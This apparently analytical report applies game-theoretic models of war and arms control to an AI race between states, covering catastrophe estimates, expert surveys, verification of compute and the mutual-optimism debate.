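| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | −0.300 |

When the state loses faith in its rival's controls, b rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The state's gain from racing rises from 0.425 to 0.675 because standing aside now looks worse. But the race looks worse too, so the state's minimum demand in an enforceable pact falls from 0.325 to 0.075. If both states distrust each other's controls this much, their demands add up to only 0.15. That leaves plenty of room for a deal, but without someone to enforce it, both states would have a stronger reason to race than before.

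Two such governments could each sincerely call AI a danger to humanity, yet ask for very little in a treaty and not slow down at all until it was in force. An observer might think they were lying about the danger.

If the bargaining range is wide enough, a deal can also exist despite a lot of mutual optimism. If each state put its own chance of winning at 0.75, each would demand about 0.44, so a deal would still be possible. But optimism about winning makes the race look safer to a state that trusts only itself to control AI. Such a state puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 17.5 percent if it thinks it has an even chance of winning, but at 7.5 percent if it thinks its chance is 0.9, even though its opinion of each side's engineers hasn't changed.

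In the last row of the table, the state discovers that its own systems are as dangerous as its rival's. Its minimum demand falls below zero, so it would give something up to end the race, and its gain from racing falls from 0.675 to 0.300. It still gains because standing aside would leave it exposed to the same danger without any chance of the prize, so a race can continue even when both sides fear it equally. But doubts about its own controls make a state easier to satisfy in a pact and less eager to race without one. Warnings about the rival's controls also make it easier to satisfy in a pact, but more eager to race without one. Sharing safety methods with the rival would weaken the state's motive to race, though it would also raise its minimum demand.

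*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence, uses almost the same payoffs. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and the winner's choice determines the danger to both. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that pauses can still win, but it gives its rival a speed advantage.

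In a winner-takes-all race between evenly matched rivals, the model's formulas imply that a mutual pause can hold once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if a catastrophe were at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state would keep to a pause if it trusted the other to do so and would race if it did not. Both figures assume the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty plotted in the paper.

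In this model, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, not on which state won, and both states agree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues expect that different beliefs about the cost of a catastrophe would matter, but they leave the question for future work. The table above suggests that different beliefs about the probability of a catastrophe would matter too, and that they could help a pact but make restraint without one less likely.

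### How far AI researchers disagree

A government that asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is could find support for almost any answer. The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asked them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

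AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 percent, so the typical researcher had become more worried. The mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls up, had risen only slightly, to 18.3 percent.

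The spread of estimates matters more for a negotiation than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024 a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. AI Impacts also pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of these researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. So between about a quarter and a half of them were above the 15.4 percent threshold in the example.

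Suppose the two governments with chances of 0.7 and 0.6 both took their catastrophe estimate from this survey. If they chose 25 percent, they could settle even with D at zero. If they chose the median, they could settle as long as D was above 0.35, which would be true for any government that thinks extinction is clearly worse than defeat. If they chose 1 percent, D would have to be above 9.35. Many respectable researchers would support each of these choices.

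Roussel and colleagues also drew on surveys for their 15 percent. They cited median forecasts of about 5 percent for extinction, and an older survey in which researchers gave a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They used their own judgement to choose a figure between such results, and no survey produced it. At exactly 15 percent, the two optimistic governments would just miss a deal if D were zero, because their demands would add up to 1.005.

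Fewer than one in nine of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that people attending a public event at Harvard about the danger gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent to a slightly different version of the same question before the event.

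Wording also changes the answers. The version of the question closest to r, in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause of the extinction or disempowerment. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer to this version in 2023 was 10 percent, while the medians for the others were 5 percent. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any cause, so part of the difference must come from the wording or from who happened to answer.

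Researchers can also seem much less worried about extinction when a survey question doesn't mention it. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent) among the concerns researchers named in their own words. These results don't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

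Two smaller polls show the same division. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system might pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4 percent found this very plausible, 33.3 percent somewhat plausible and 7.8 percent not at all plausible.

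Two governments that quote the same chance of catastrophe may mean different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. In May and June 2026, the median member of its panel of AI experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, but there a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A country could suffer that loss and still win the race, so the risk of it would have little effect on the value of racing.

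Loss of control in the ordinary sense need not be a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. A Chinese official who puts loss of control at 30 percent and an American who puts it at 5 percent might not really disagree, if the Chinese official is counting systems that escape and do limited damage.

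Most of the surveys also measure something broader than r, because respondents forecast what will happen, including the possibility that governments will step in. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. The chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained race could therefore be higher than their estimates. The questions quoted here also don't distinguish a catastrophe caused by American systems from one caused by Chinese systems, so they can't show how many researchers trust one country's controls more than the other's.

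### Would more evidence bring the estimates together?

Much of the disagreement concerns what kind of thing advanced AI will be. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found two camps. According to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), one camp sees AI as a controllable tool and considers catastrophe unlikely, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and considers catastrophe likely. Field also found that many machine learning experts had encountered few of the central ideas of AI safety. Some of them might change their minds if they studied the arguments. But two governments that employed experts from different camps could hold very different estimates of the risk even if neither had secret information.

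Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists a figure of 70 percent for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent.

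Sceptics object to how people arrive at such figures. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could easily make a virus able to wipe out humanity, because many steps have to happen in the right order and at the right temperature. This is a good objection to one route to extinction but a weaker one to a high catastrophe estimate in general, since AI systems could take away people's power to decide their own future without killing them.

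New evidence has made some people more worried without settling the dispute. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) described a sharp rise in alarm among researchers who fear an AI takeover, and noted that many of their premises remain hotly contested. The most influential evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

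Faster progress increases the danger because it leaves less time to find and fix failures of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Two governments could agree about how to control AI but estimate r very differently because they expect AI to develop at different speeds.

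METR's report might have helped them agree on the speed, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it regarded as proprietary and potentially useful to competitors trying to speed up their own research.

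## Why rivals do not simply tell each other what they know

Governments also have reasons to keep evidence to themselves, even when sharing it would help them reach a deal. Fearon asked why German leaders in July 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia whether they would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. Honest answers might have prevented the First World War. He argued that since states can talk to each other, a lack of information can't be the whole cause of a war, and the cause must include whatever stops them from sharing what they know.

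### Why a government may risk a refusal

Slantchev and Tarar use a model to show how private information can make talks between two rational states fail. State A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to State B. If B refuses, the result is war or, in AI rivalry, a race. B is either strong, with probability ph of winning, or weak, with a smaller probability pw. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B is strong with probability q.

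Suppose ph is 0.6, pw is 0.3 and the contest costs each side 0.05. A strong B will accept no less than 0.55 of the prize, and a weak B no less than 0.25. A therefore has two sensible offers. If A offers 0.55, B will accept whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 0.45. If A offers 0.25, a weak B will accept and A keeps 0.75, but a strong B will refuse, and the contest that follows is worth 0.35 to A.

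The low offer gains A 0.30 if B is weak and loses it 0.10 if B is strong. If A thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.55 on average, which beats a certain 0.45. A will make the low offer even though it knows that talks will break down half the time. Political scientists call this choice the risk-return trade-off. A takes the risk whenever q is at or below a threshold k:

k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cA + cB).

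Here k is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. A has to be more than 75 percent sure that B is strong before it makes the offer that B is certain to accept.

Talks can therefore fail even when mutual optimism is too small to rule out a deal, because one side may still ask for too much. Suppose A puts the probability that B is strong at 0.7. A then gives itself a 0.49 chance of winning, and a strong B gives itself 0.6. After costs, their minimum demands are 0.44 and 0.55, which add up to 0.99, so a deal exists. But the low offer is worth 0.47 to A and the safe one 0.45, so A still risks the low offer.

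In the model, a refusal ends the talks. Slantchev and Tarar reply to critics who think A should be able to improve its offer after a refusal. One difficulty with allowing this is that a weak B would have a reason to refuse the first offer if it expected a better second one.

The model leaves out loss of control. The following extension is this report's own, as are the AI examples in the rest of the section. If both sides hold the same catastrophe estimate r, and D is zero, the threshold becomes

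k = (1 − r)(ph − pw) / [(1 − r)(ph − pw) + r + cA + cB].

The danger of the race makes a low offer a worse gamble for A. The danger lowers a strong B's minimum demand by more than a weak B's, so the gap between the two demands narrows and A gains less by offering only the lower one. A refusal also does A more harm, because it starts the race.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What A keeps after the safe offer | 0.45 | 0.57 |
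| What A keeps if a weak B accepts the low offer | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| What A expects from racing a strong B | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Average value of the low offer when q is 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Threshold k | 0.75 | 0.44 |

With r at 0.2, the same A, with the same belief about B's strength, makes the safe offer, and the talks succeed. A switches to the safe offer once r passes about 15.4 percent, or 6.1 percent if D is 1. These thresholds match those for the two governments with chances of 0.7 and 0.6 only by coincidence. Shared fear can therefore make a government bargain more carefully even if it learns nothing new about its rival's strength. But A has to know that B shares the fear, because otherwise it can't tell what B would accept.

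### Why a plain statement changes nothing

If A believed B whenever B said it was strong, a weak B would say so too, because it would get 0.55 instead of 0.25. A would then hear the same claim from a weak B as from a strong one and learn nothing from it. Fearon showed that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, A will generally make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. He allowed for exceptions, such as states that deal with each other so often that a reputation for honesty is worth keeping.

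On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, so the warning had little effect on Berlin.

Germany also concealed its support for Austria's plans, because open support would have made it look like the aggressor. Its chancellor pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more strongly.

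### What governments gain by misleading each other about AI

A government that seems to be winning the race can ask for more in a deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its progress. In a statement quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Donald Trump insisted that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so. He would have had a reason to say this even if he doubted it. AI companies also want to impress customers and investors, and a foreign government may treat their claims as evidence of national strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers linked the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to American state power.

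A government that is far ahead might play down its progress because looking too strong might provoke a preventive attack, while a weaker one might exaggerate. Rivals therefore can't correct for misleading claims by assuming that every government is a little behind where it claims to be.

Some governments would like to prove their strength, but revealing it would destroy their advantage. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. It repeatedly offered compromises, but the tsar and his advisers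 made no real concessions because they thought Japan would have to settle for less.

Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake by talking. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

In AI, disclosure could do even more harm to the side that discloses, because the rival might copy what it sees. Suppose a new training method gives A a 0.7 chance of winning, while B, which doesn't know about it, thinks the race is even. A could prove its claim by showing B the method, but if B then adopts it, the race becomes even and A's minimum demand falls from 0.65 to 0.45. A secret way into the rival's computer networks is just as hard to use in bargaining, because the rival would close it after learning about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that a state might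 enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

A government also has a reason to hide how much it fears a catastrophe. Suppose both sides agree that the race is even and that racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, with D at zero. A puts r at 0.05 but doesn't know B's estimate. If B also puts r at 0.05, it will demand at least 0.425. If B puts r at 0.3, it will accept 0.30. A will offer only 0.30 if B admits that it is afraid, so B does better by seeming calm. But if A suspects that B is hiding its fear, and puts the probability that B is calm below about 45 percent, A will gamble on the lower offer, which a B that really is calm will refuse.

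These two governments can fail to reach a deal even though they agree about who would win. Fearon noted that states also hide how much a conflict would hurt them to protect their reputation, because a concession in one dispute may encourage challenges elsewhere. A government might worry that pleading for a pause in AI development would make it look weak over trade or territory.

Finally, each government gains if its rival becomes more afraid, because a frightened rival will accept less. Each therefore wants the other to hear alarming things about AI, whether or not they are true. This makes even an honest warning look like a ploy, including one given at an official meeting such as the 2024 US-China talks on AI in Geneva. A warning may look like an attempt to catch up if it comes from the side that is behind, or an attempt to keep others out if it comes from the leader.

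Still, a warning is slightly better evidence than a boast. A boast improves the speaker's terms if the rival believes it. A warning may lower the rival's demands, but it also suggests that the speaker is afraid and would accept less. A government would most like its rival to believe the danger is real but doubt that the government itself is worried.

### What outsiders can see

Governments can check some of each other's claims independently. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of advanced chips, fast connections between them, electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph the data centres, and analysts can track power supplies and chip sales. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that a state could hardly hide them.

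Even partial information of this kind can help. Suppose A could count B's chips well enough to narrow the possible values of B's chance of winning from 0.6 or 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.4. If there were no danger of catastrophe, the threshold k would fall from 0.75 to 0.50. A would then make the safe offer whenever it thought B more likely to be strong than weak, because it would no longer gain much from a low offer.

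A satellite can't photograph an algorithm or an unreleased model. The same building might be used to train a new system, answer customers' questions or do work for an intelligence agency. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that better algorithms can get more capability out of the same computing power, and that a model can gain new abilities by spending longer on a problem, without another training run. Two governments could therefore agree on the number of chips in each country and still disagree about what those chips can do.

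Proving that something doesn't exist is harder still. As Patell and Guest explain, a government that promised not to build AI with certain dangerous abilities would have to show that its known systems lacked them and that it had no secret systems. To rule out secret systems, it might have to let its rival track large amounts of computing power across the country.

### Inspections that double as spying

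A government that doubts its rival's claims could ask to inspect the rival's data centres. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most attempts at arms control run into difficulty over inspections. Arming is wasteful for the same reason as war, so rivals should be able to agree to do less of it. Inspections can remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for rivals' failure to agree. But inspectors who visit a military base to check that it has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

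A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. Leaving out their discounting of the future, the first state will keep to the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − m.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can gain from the deal compared with having no deal, G is what it gains if the secret effort succeeds, and m is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the state loses the benefits of the deal if its effort succeeds or is detected. The right side is the expected gain.

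Suppose racing would reduce the payoff of each of two evenly matched states by 0.05. A secret project would reduce a state's payoff by 0.01 and have a 0.2 chance of succeeding in a given period, and success would guarantee victory in the race. If there is no danger of catastrophe, a deal is worth at most 0.10 to the state that might cheat, and it will hold only if inspectors can detect cheating at least 87.5 percent of the time. If both states put the risk of catastrophe, r, at 0.2 and D is zero, the deal is worth up to 0.30, and a detection rate of about 4 percent is enough.

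A state can also tolerate more spying when the danger is greater. If r is zero, the inspected state would rather race than admit inspectors whose findings would raise its rival's chance of winning by more than 0.10. If r is 0.2, it could accept an increase of up to 0.375. Mutual inspections might offset some of the harm, although Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm and be inspected.

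These figures support the claim in *The Manhattan Trap* that states would accept imperfect verification, and some loss of secrets, to avoid a race to superintelligence. But the claim depends on both states believing that such a race is dangerous. If they are confident they can control AI, they need near-certain detection and can tolerate very little spying.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence suggests that the conflict between transparency and security is serious. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections never reassured the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that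 might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could count by spying.

Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors could also be spies. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

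*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the problem would be milder for superintelligence than for most weapons. Inspections are easiest when the banned activity looks different from permitted ones and takes place apart from them. AI in general does not meet these conditions because armies and businesses use the same systems. A superintelligence project might meet them, the paper argues, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. States could also keep the chips that train new systems away from those that run military systems.

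Daley is less confident, because one large cluster of chips may serve commercial, scientific and military users at the same time. Inspectors checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings are used for secret work. His case is the stronger one as long as superintelligence projects use the same kind of data centre as commercial ones. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that control would become harder if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power.

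Several proposals try to reduce what inspectors see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites. It also suggests that AI systems might one day examine secret material and report only whether a state had complied, though this would require AI that both sides could trust. Governments that needed verification soon would have to rely heavily on low-tech methods.

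*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes confidential computing as promising. In this approach, chips keep data sealed while they process it and can certify which program they ran. The paper expresses more doubt about zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the evidence for it. In early 2025, these proofs still required enormous amounts of extra computation when applied to AI, and they didn't hide the model's design.

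Better technology may not solve the problem because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues, it can also improve spying. Daley notes that even narrow reports about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to a rival that combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. If the inspected state responds by releasing less, the treaty's opponents in the other country can call it unverifiable and demand more access. Daley wants states to test beforehand what each method reveals, but he doubts that they can prevent every leak.

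A perfectly discreet inspection could show that a state had kept to a cap on computing power without revealing how good its algorithms were. That would help two governments keep a deal they had already made. But it would do little to reduce their mutual optimism about winning without a deal, because it would hide the facts they disagreed about.

A government that expects to win may not want inspections. Daley thinks rivals might agree to warn each other about large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, a warning would hurt the leader by giving its rival time to respond. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that, in arms control generally, both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would enforce it.

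### Signals that are hard to fake

If a rival doesn't believe what a government says, the government can try to convince it through actions. Fearon argued that an action reveals strength or determination only if a weaker or less determined state might be unwilling to take it. Mobilising troops can work because it creates a real risk of war, which a bluffing state has more reason to fear. But the signal can also cause the war it was meant to prevent. Slantchev and Tarar count this as another way mutual optimism leads to fighting, since each side takes risks to make the other less optimistic.

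Convincing signals may be scarce. In the first example, with no danger of catastrophe, a strong B could get 0.55 by racing and at most 0.65 in a deal, so it would gain no more than 0.10 by proving its strength. A weak B would gain at least 0.30 by appearing strong. A convincing signal would therefore have to lower a strong B's payoff by less than 0.10 and a weak B's by more than 0.30.

A state might show its AI capability by publishing the solution to a hard problem that only a very capable system could have found. This would be easy for a state with such a system and nearly impossible for one without it, and it need not reveal the method. But the solution would show only the minimum the system could do, not how long the state's lead would last, and publishing it might affect how hard the rival raced. Building huge data centres would show determination more visibly, but it would also speed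 up the race, much as mobilising troops can bring on a war.

A government might instead want to signal that it would not abuse a victory. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Spending money up front would not help much. An aggressive government would spend it too, because it would gain even more than a peaceful one by avoiding attack until its AI was ready. A promise to keep paying has the same weakness if the government must pay regardless of how it behaves.

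A public promise could work better, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But a state with overwhelming power might not care, and its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest think escrow is more likely to work. In escrow, a state hands over valuable assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. The assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and even a sum that is enormous today might not matter much to a country whose economy AI had transformed. New leaders might also have different goals. Regular diplomacy could provide some evidence of whether intentions had changed, although private assurances are easy to give.

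A government could show that it sincerely feared a catastrophe by slowing its own laboratories. Suppose a temporary halt lowers its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4 but cuts the danger by a third. With D at 1 and a net cost of racing of 0.05, a government that had put r at 0.3 would gain about 0.07 from the halt, even if its rival did nothing, while one that had put r at 0.05 would lose about 0.07. The confident government might still imitate the fearful one if frightening its rival gained it more than the halt lost it, so a longer halt that required a greater sacrifice would be more convincing.

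## Whether rational rivals would see through their own optimism

If two governments both expect to win the AI race, each should wonder why the other is so confident. The rival has its own experts, spies and secret programmes, so its willingness to race suggests that it may know something the other doesn't. A rational government would therefore lower its estimate of its own chances. Its rival would do the same, and the optimism might disappear before it did any harm. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, turned this idea into a theorem and concluded that mutual optimism can't explain a war between rational states. If the theorem also applies to AI, optimistic estimates of winning, such as 0.7 and 0.6, could not be the reason two rational governments keep racing.

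### The dice game

Fey and Ramsay begin with a bet in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then say at the same moment whether they want to play, and they play only if both agree. The player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and a tie pays nothing. If they play, each also pays a fee of less than 1/6.

If Alice thinks only about her own die, she will play with a 4 or higher. With a 4, she has three chances in six of winning and two of losing, so she expects to gain 1/6, which is more than the fee. With a 3 she expects to lose. If Bob thinks the same way, they will play a quarter of the time, and each time both will expect to come out ahead.

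But Alice can work out that Bob plays only with a 4 or higher. If she has a 4 herself, she can at best tie, so she should decline, and so should Bob if he has a 4. Each now knows that the other plays only with a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and they should decline with a 5 too. If they played only with 6s, they would always tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither of them ever plays, whatever they roll.

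Alice's 5 will probably beat Bob's die, but she would be wrong to assume this still holds once Bob has agreed to play.

### The theorem

The same thing happens in any contest that meets a few conditions. Both sides know that the contest is wasteful. It takes place only if both choose it, so either side can have a settlement instead, on the same terms whichever side asks for it. The two sides start from the same beliefs and disagree only because they have since learned different things. Finally, the contest is self-evident to both, meaning that they both know about it whenever it happens. This makes it common knowledge, so each side also knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

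The proof supposes that a settlement gives A a share x of the prize and B the rest, and considers all the situations in which both would choose to fight. In each of them, A must think its chance of winning is at least x + cA, or it would settle, so its average chance across these situations is also at least x + cA. By the same reasoning, B's average chance across them is at least 1 − x + cB. The two averages must add up to 1, because one side or the other wins every war. But these minimums add up to 1 + cA + cB, which is more than 1 if fighting costs anything, so no such situations exist.

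Fey and Ramsay relate their theorem to two results from economics. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two people who start from the same beliefs can't end up with different estimates if those estimates are common knowledge. Under the no-trade theorem, it can't be common knowledge that two people both expect to gain from trading a risky asset, because the seller's willingness to sell is evidence that the asset may be worth less than the buyer thinks.

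### Is a war like a bet?

Slantchev and Tarar replied that a crisis differs from a trade. Someone who doesn't like a trade can decline it and keep what they have, but a state that declines to fight may be attacked anyway unless it offers its rival something at least as good as war.

They give an example in which nobody is uncertain about anything. Two states have equal chances of winning a prize worth 1, and each would lose the equivalent of a quarter of the prize by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2. The state with 0.2 would rather fight, but Fey and Ramsay's rules let its rival impose the settlement. War is avoided because of those rules, not because of what either side believes.

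This is a good objection to applying the theorem to real crises. Fey and Ramsay had said that they didn't expect all crises to follow their rules, which they chose to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war. But if the rules alone can prevent war, then peace under them is weak evidence against mutual optimism as a cause of war where they don't apply.

Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that rivals can learn from each other as easily as Alice and Bob do. In a trade, a confident person wants to look weak so that the other person will accept, so agreeing to the trade does show confidence. But in a crisis, a threat of war could be a weak state's bluff.

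In their own model, A makes B a single offer. They call A optimistic if it thinks the chance that B is strong is small enough to risk a low offer, and they call B optimistic if it is in fact strong. Talks then fail if and only if both are optimistic, because a pessimistic A makes an offer that even a strong B accepts, and a weak B accepts any offer A makes.

Fey and Ramsay objected that A stops being optimistic as soon as B refuses, since only a strong B would refuse. A would then like to make a better offer but can't in the model. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this is true only if there are just two kinds of B. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, that A assigns these probabilities of about 30, 33 and 37 percent, and that war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A's best offer is 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. After a refusal, A thinks there is a 47 percent chance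 that it faces the strongest B. If A could make one more final offer, it would offer 0.40, and the strongest B would refuse that too.

They also consider what would happen if A could always reopen the talks and fighting could not start until A gave up on them. A would then never have to concede anything, because B could never attack. In an AI race, however, neither side has to stop racing during the talks, so reopening them would not protect A from B's progress.

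Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”*, show that a small change to the rules can make war possible again. Suppose a state gets slightly better terms if it stands firm and its rival backs down. It may then stand firm because it thinks its rival probably won't fight, even though it could still avoid war by settling. A tiny advantage creates only a small risk of war, however, because the state will stand firm only if it thinks a fight is unlikely. For example, if the state gains 0.02 from standing firm when its rival backs down and loses 0.20 when its rival fights, it will stand firm only if it puts the chance of a fight below about 9 percent.

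### When either side can start the contest

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, dropped the assumption that both sides must choose war for it to happen. They found that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary for war nor always sufficient.

One of their examples involves an unproven military technology, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each state is equally likely to have the weapon, a defence against it, or neither, and knows only what it has itself. The table gives a state's chance of winning.

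| | Rival has the weapon | Rival has the defence | Rival has neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State has the weapon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| State has the defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| State has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Peace gives each state half of the prize. If war reduces each state's payoff by 0.05, a state with either the weapon or the defence expects about 0.52 from war and is therefore optimistic. But only states with the weapon attack. A state with the defence realises that its decision matters only if its rival isn't already attacking, which means the rival doesn't have the weapon. Against such a rival, its chance of winning is only 0.5, so it expects 0.45 from war and prefers peace.

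Two states that both have the defence are therefore both optimistic, but they don't fight. A state with the weapon attacks a state with neither the weapon nor the defence, even though the victim is pessimistic. Inference removes some of the optimism, as it did in the dice game, but doesn't prevent the war.

In another example, war occurs because each state expects it, even though neither is optimistic. Each state is equally likely to be one of three types, one of which has a weakness that the other two can exploit. If war costs 0.10, no state expects more than 0.45 from it on average, and all of them can live in peace. But if each state expects its rival to attack unless the rival has the weakness, a state without the weakness knows that its choice matters only against a vulnerable rival, which it would beat 65 percent of the time. It therefore attacks too, and war breaks out in eight cases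 out of nine.

Fey and Ramsay compare mutual optimism to two students who share an office. If both are there and the light is on, either could have turned it on alone, so the presence of both doesn't show that it took two. Likewise, if either side can start a war and the terms of peace are fixed, one state that expects to do better by fighting is enough to create some risk of war.

Fey and Ramsay also object to how Slantchev and Tarar define optimism. A counts as optimistic in exactly those cases where it makes the risky offer, so the two go together by definition. Fey and Ramsay add that Slantchev and Tarar's result no longer holds exactly if B is even slightly uncertain about A's strength, because a weak B will then sometimes refuse as well. This objection matters less, since such refusals become very rare as the uncertainty shrinks.

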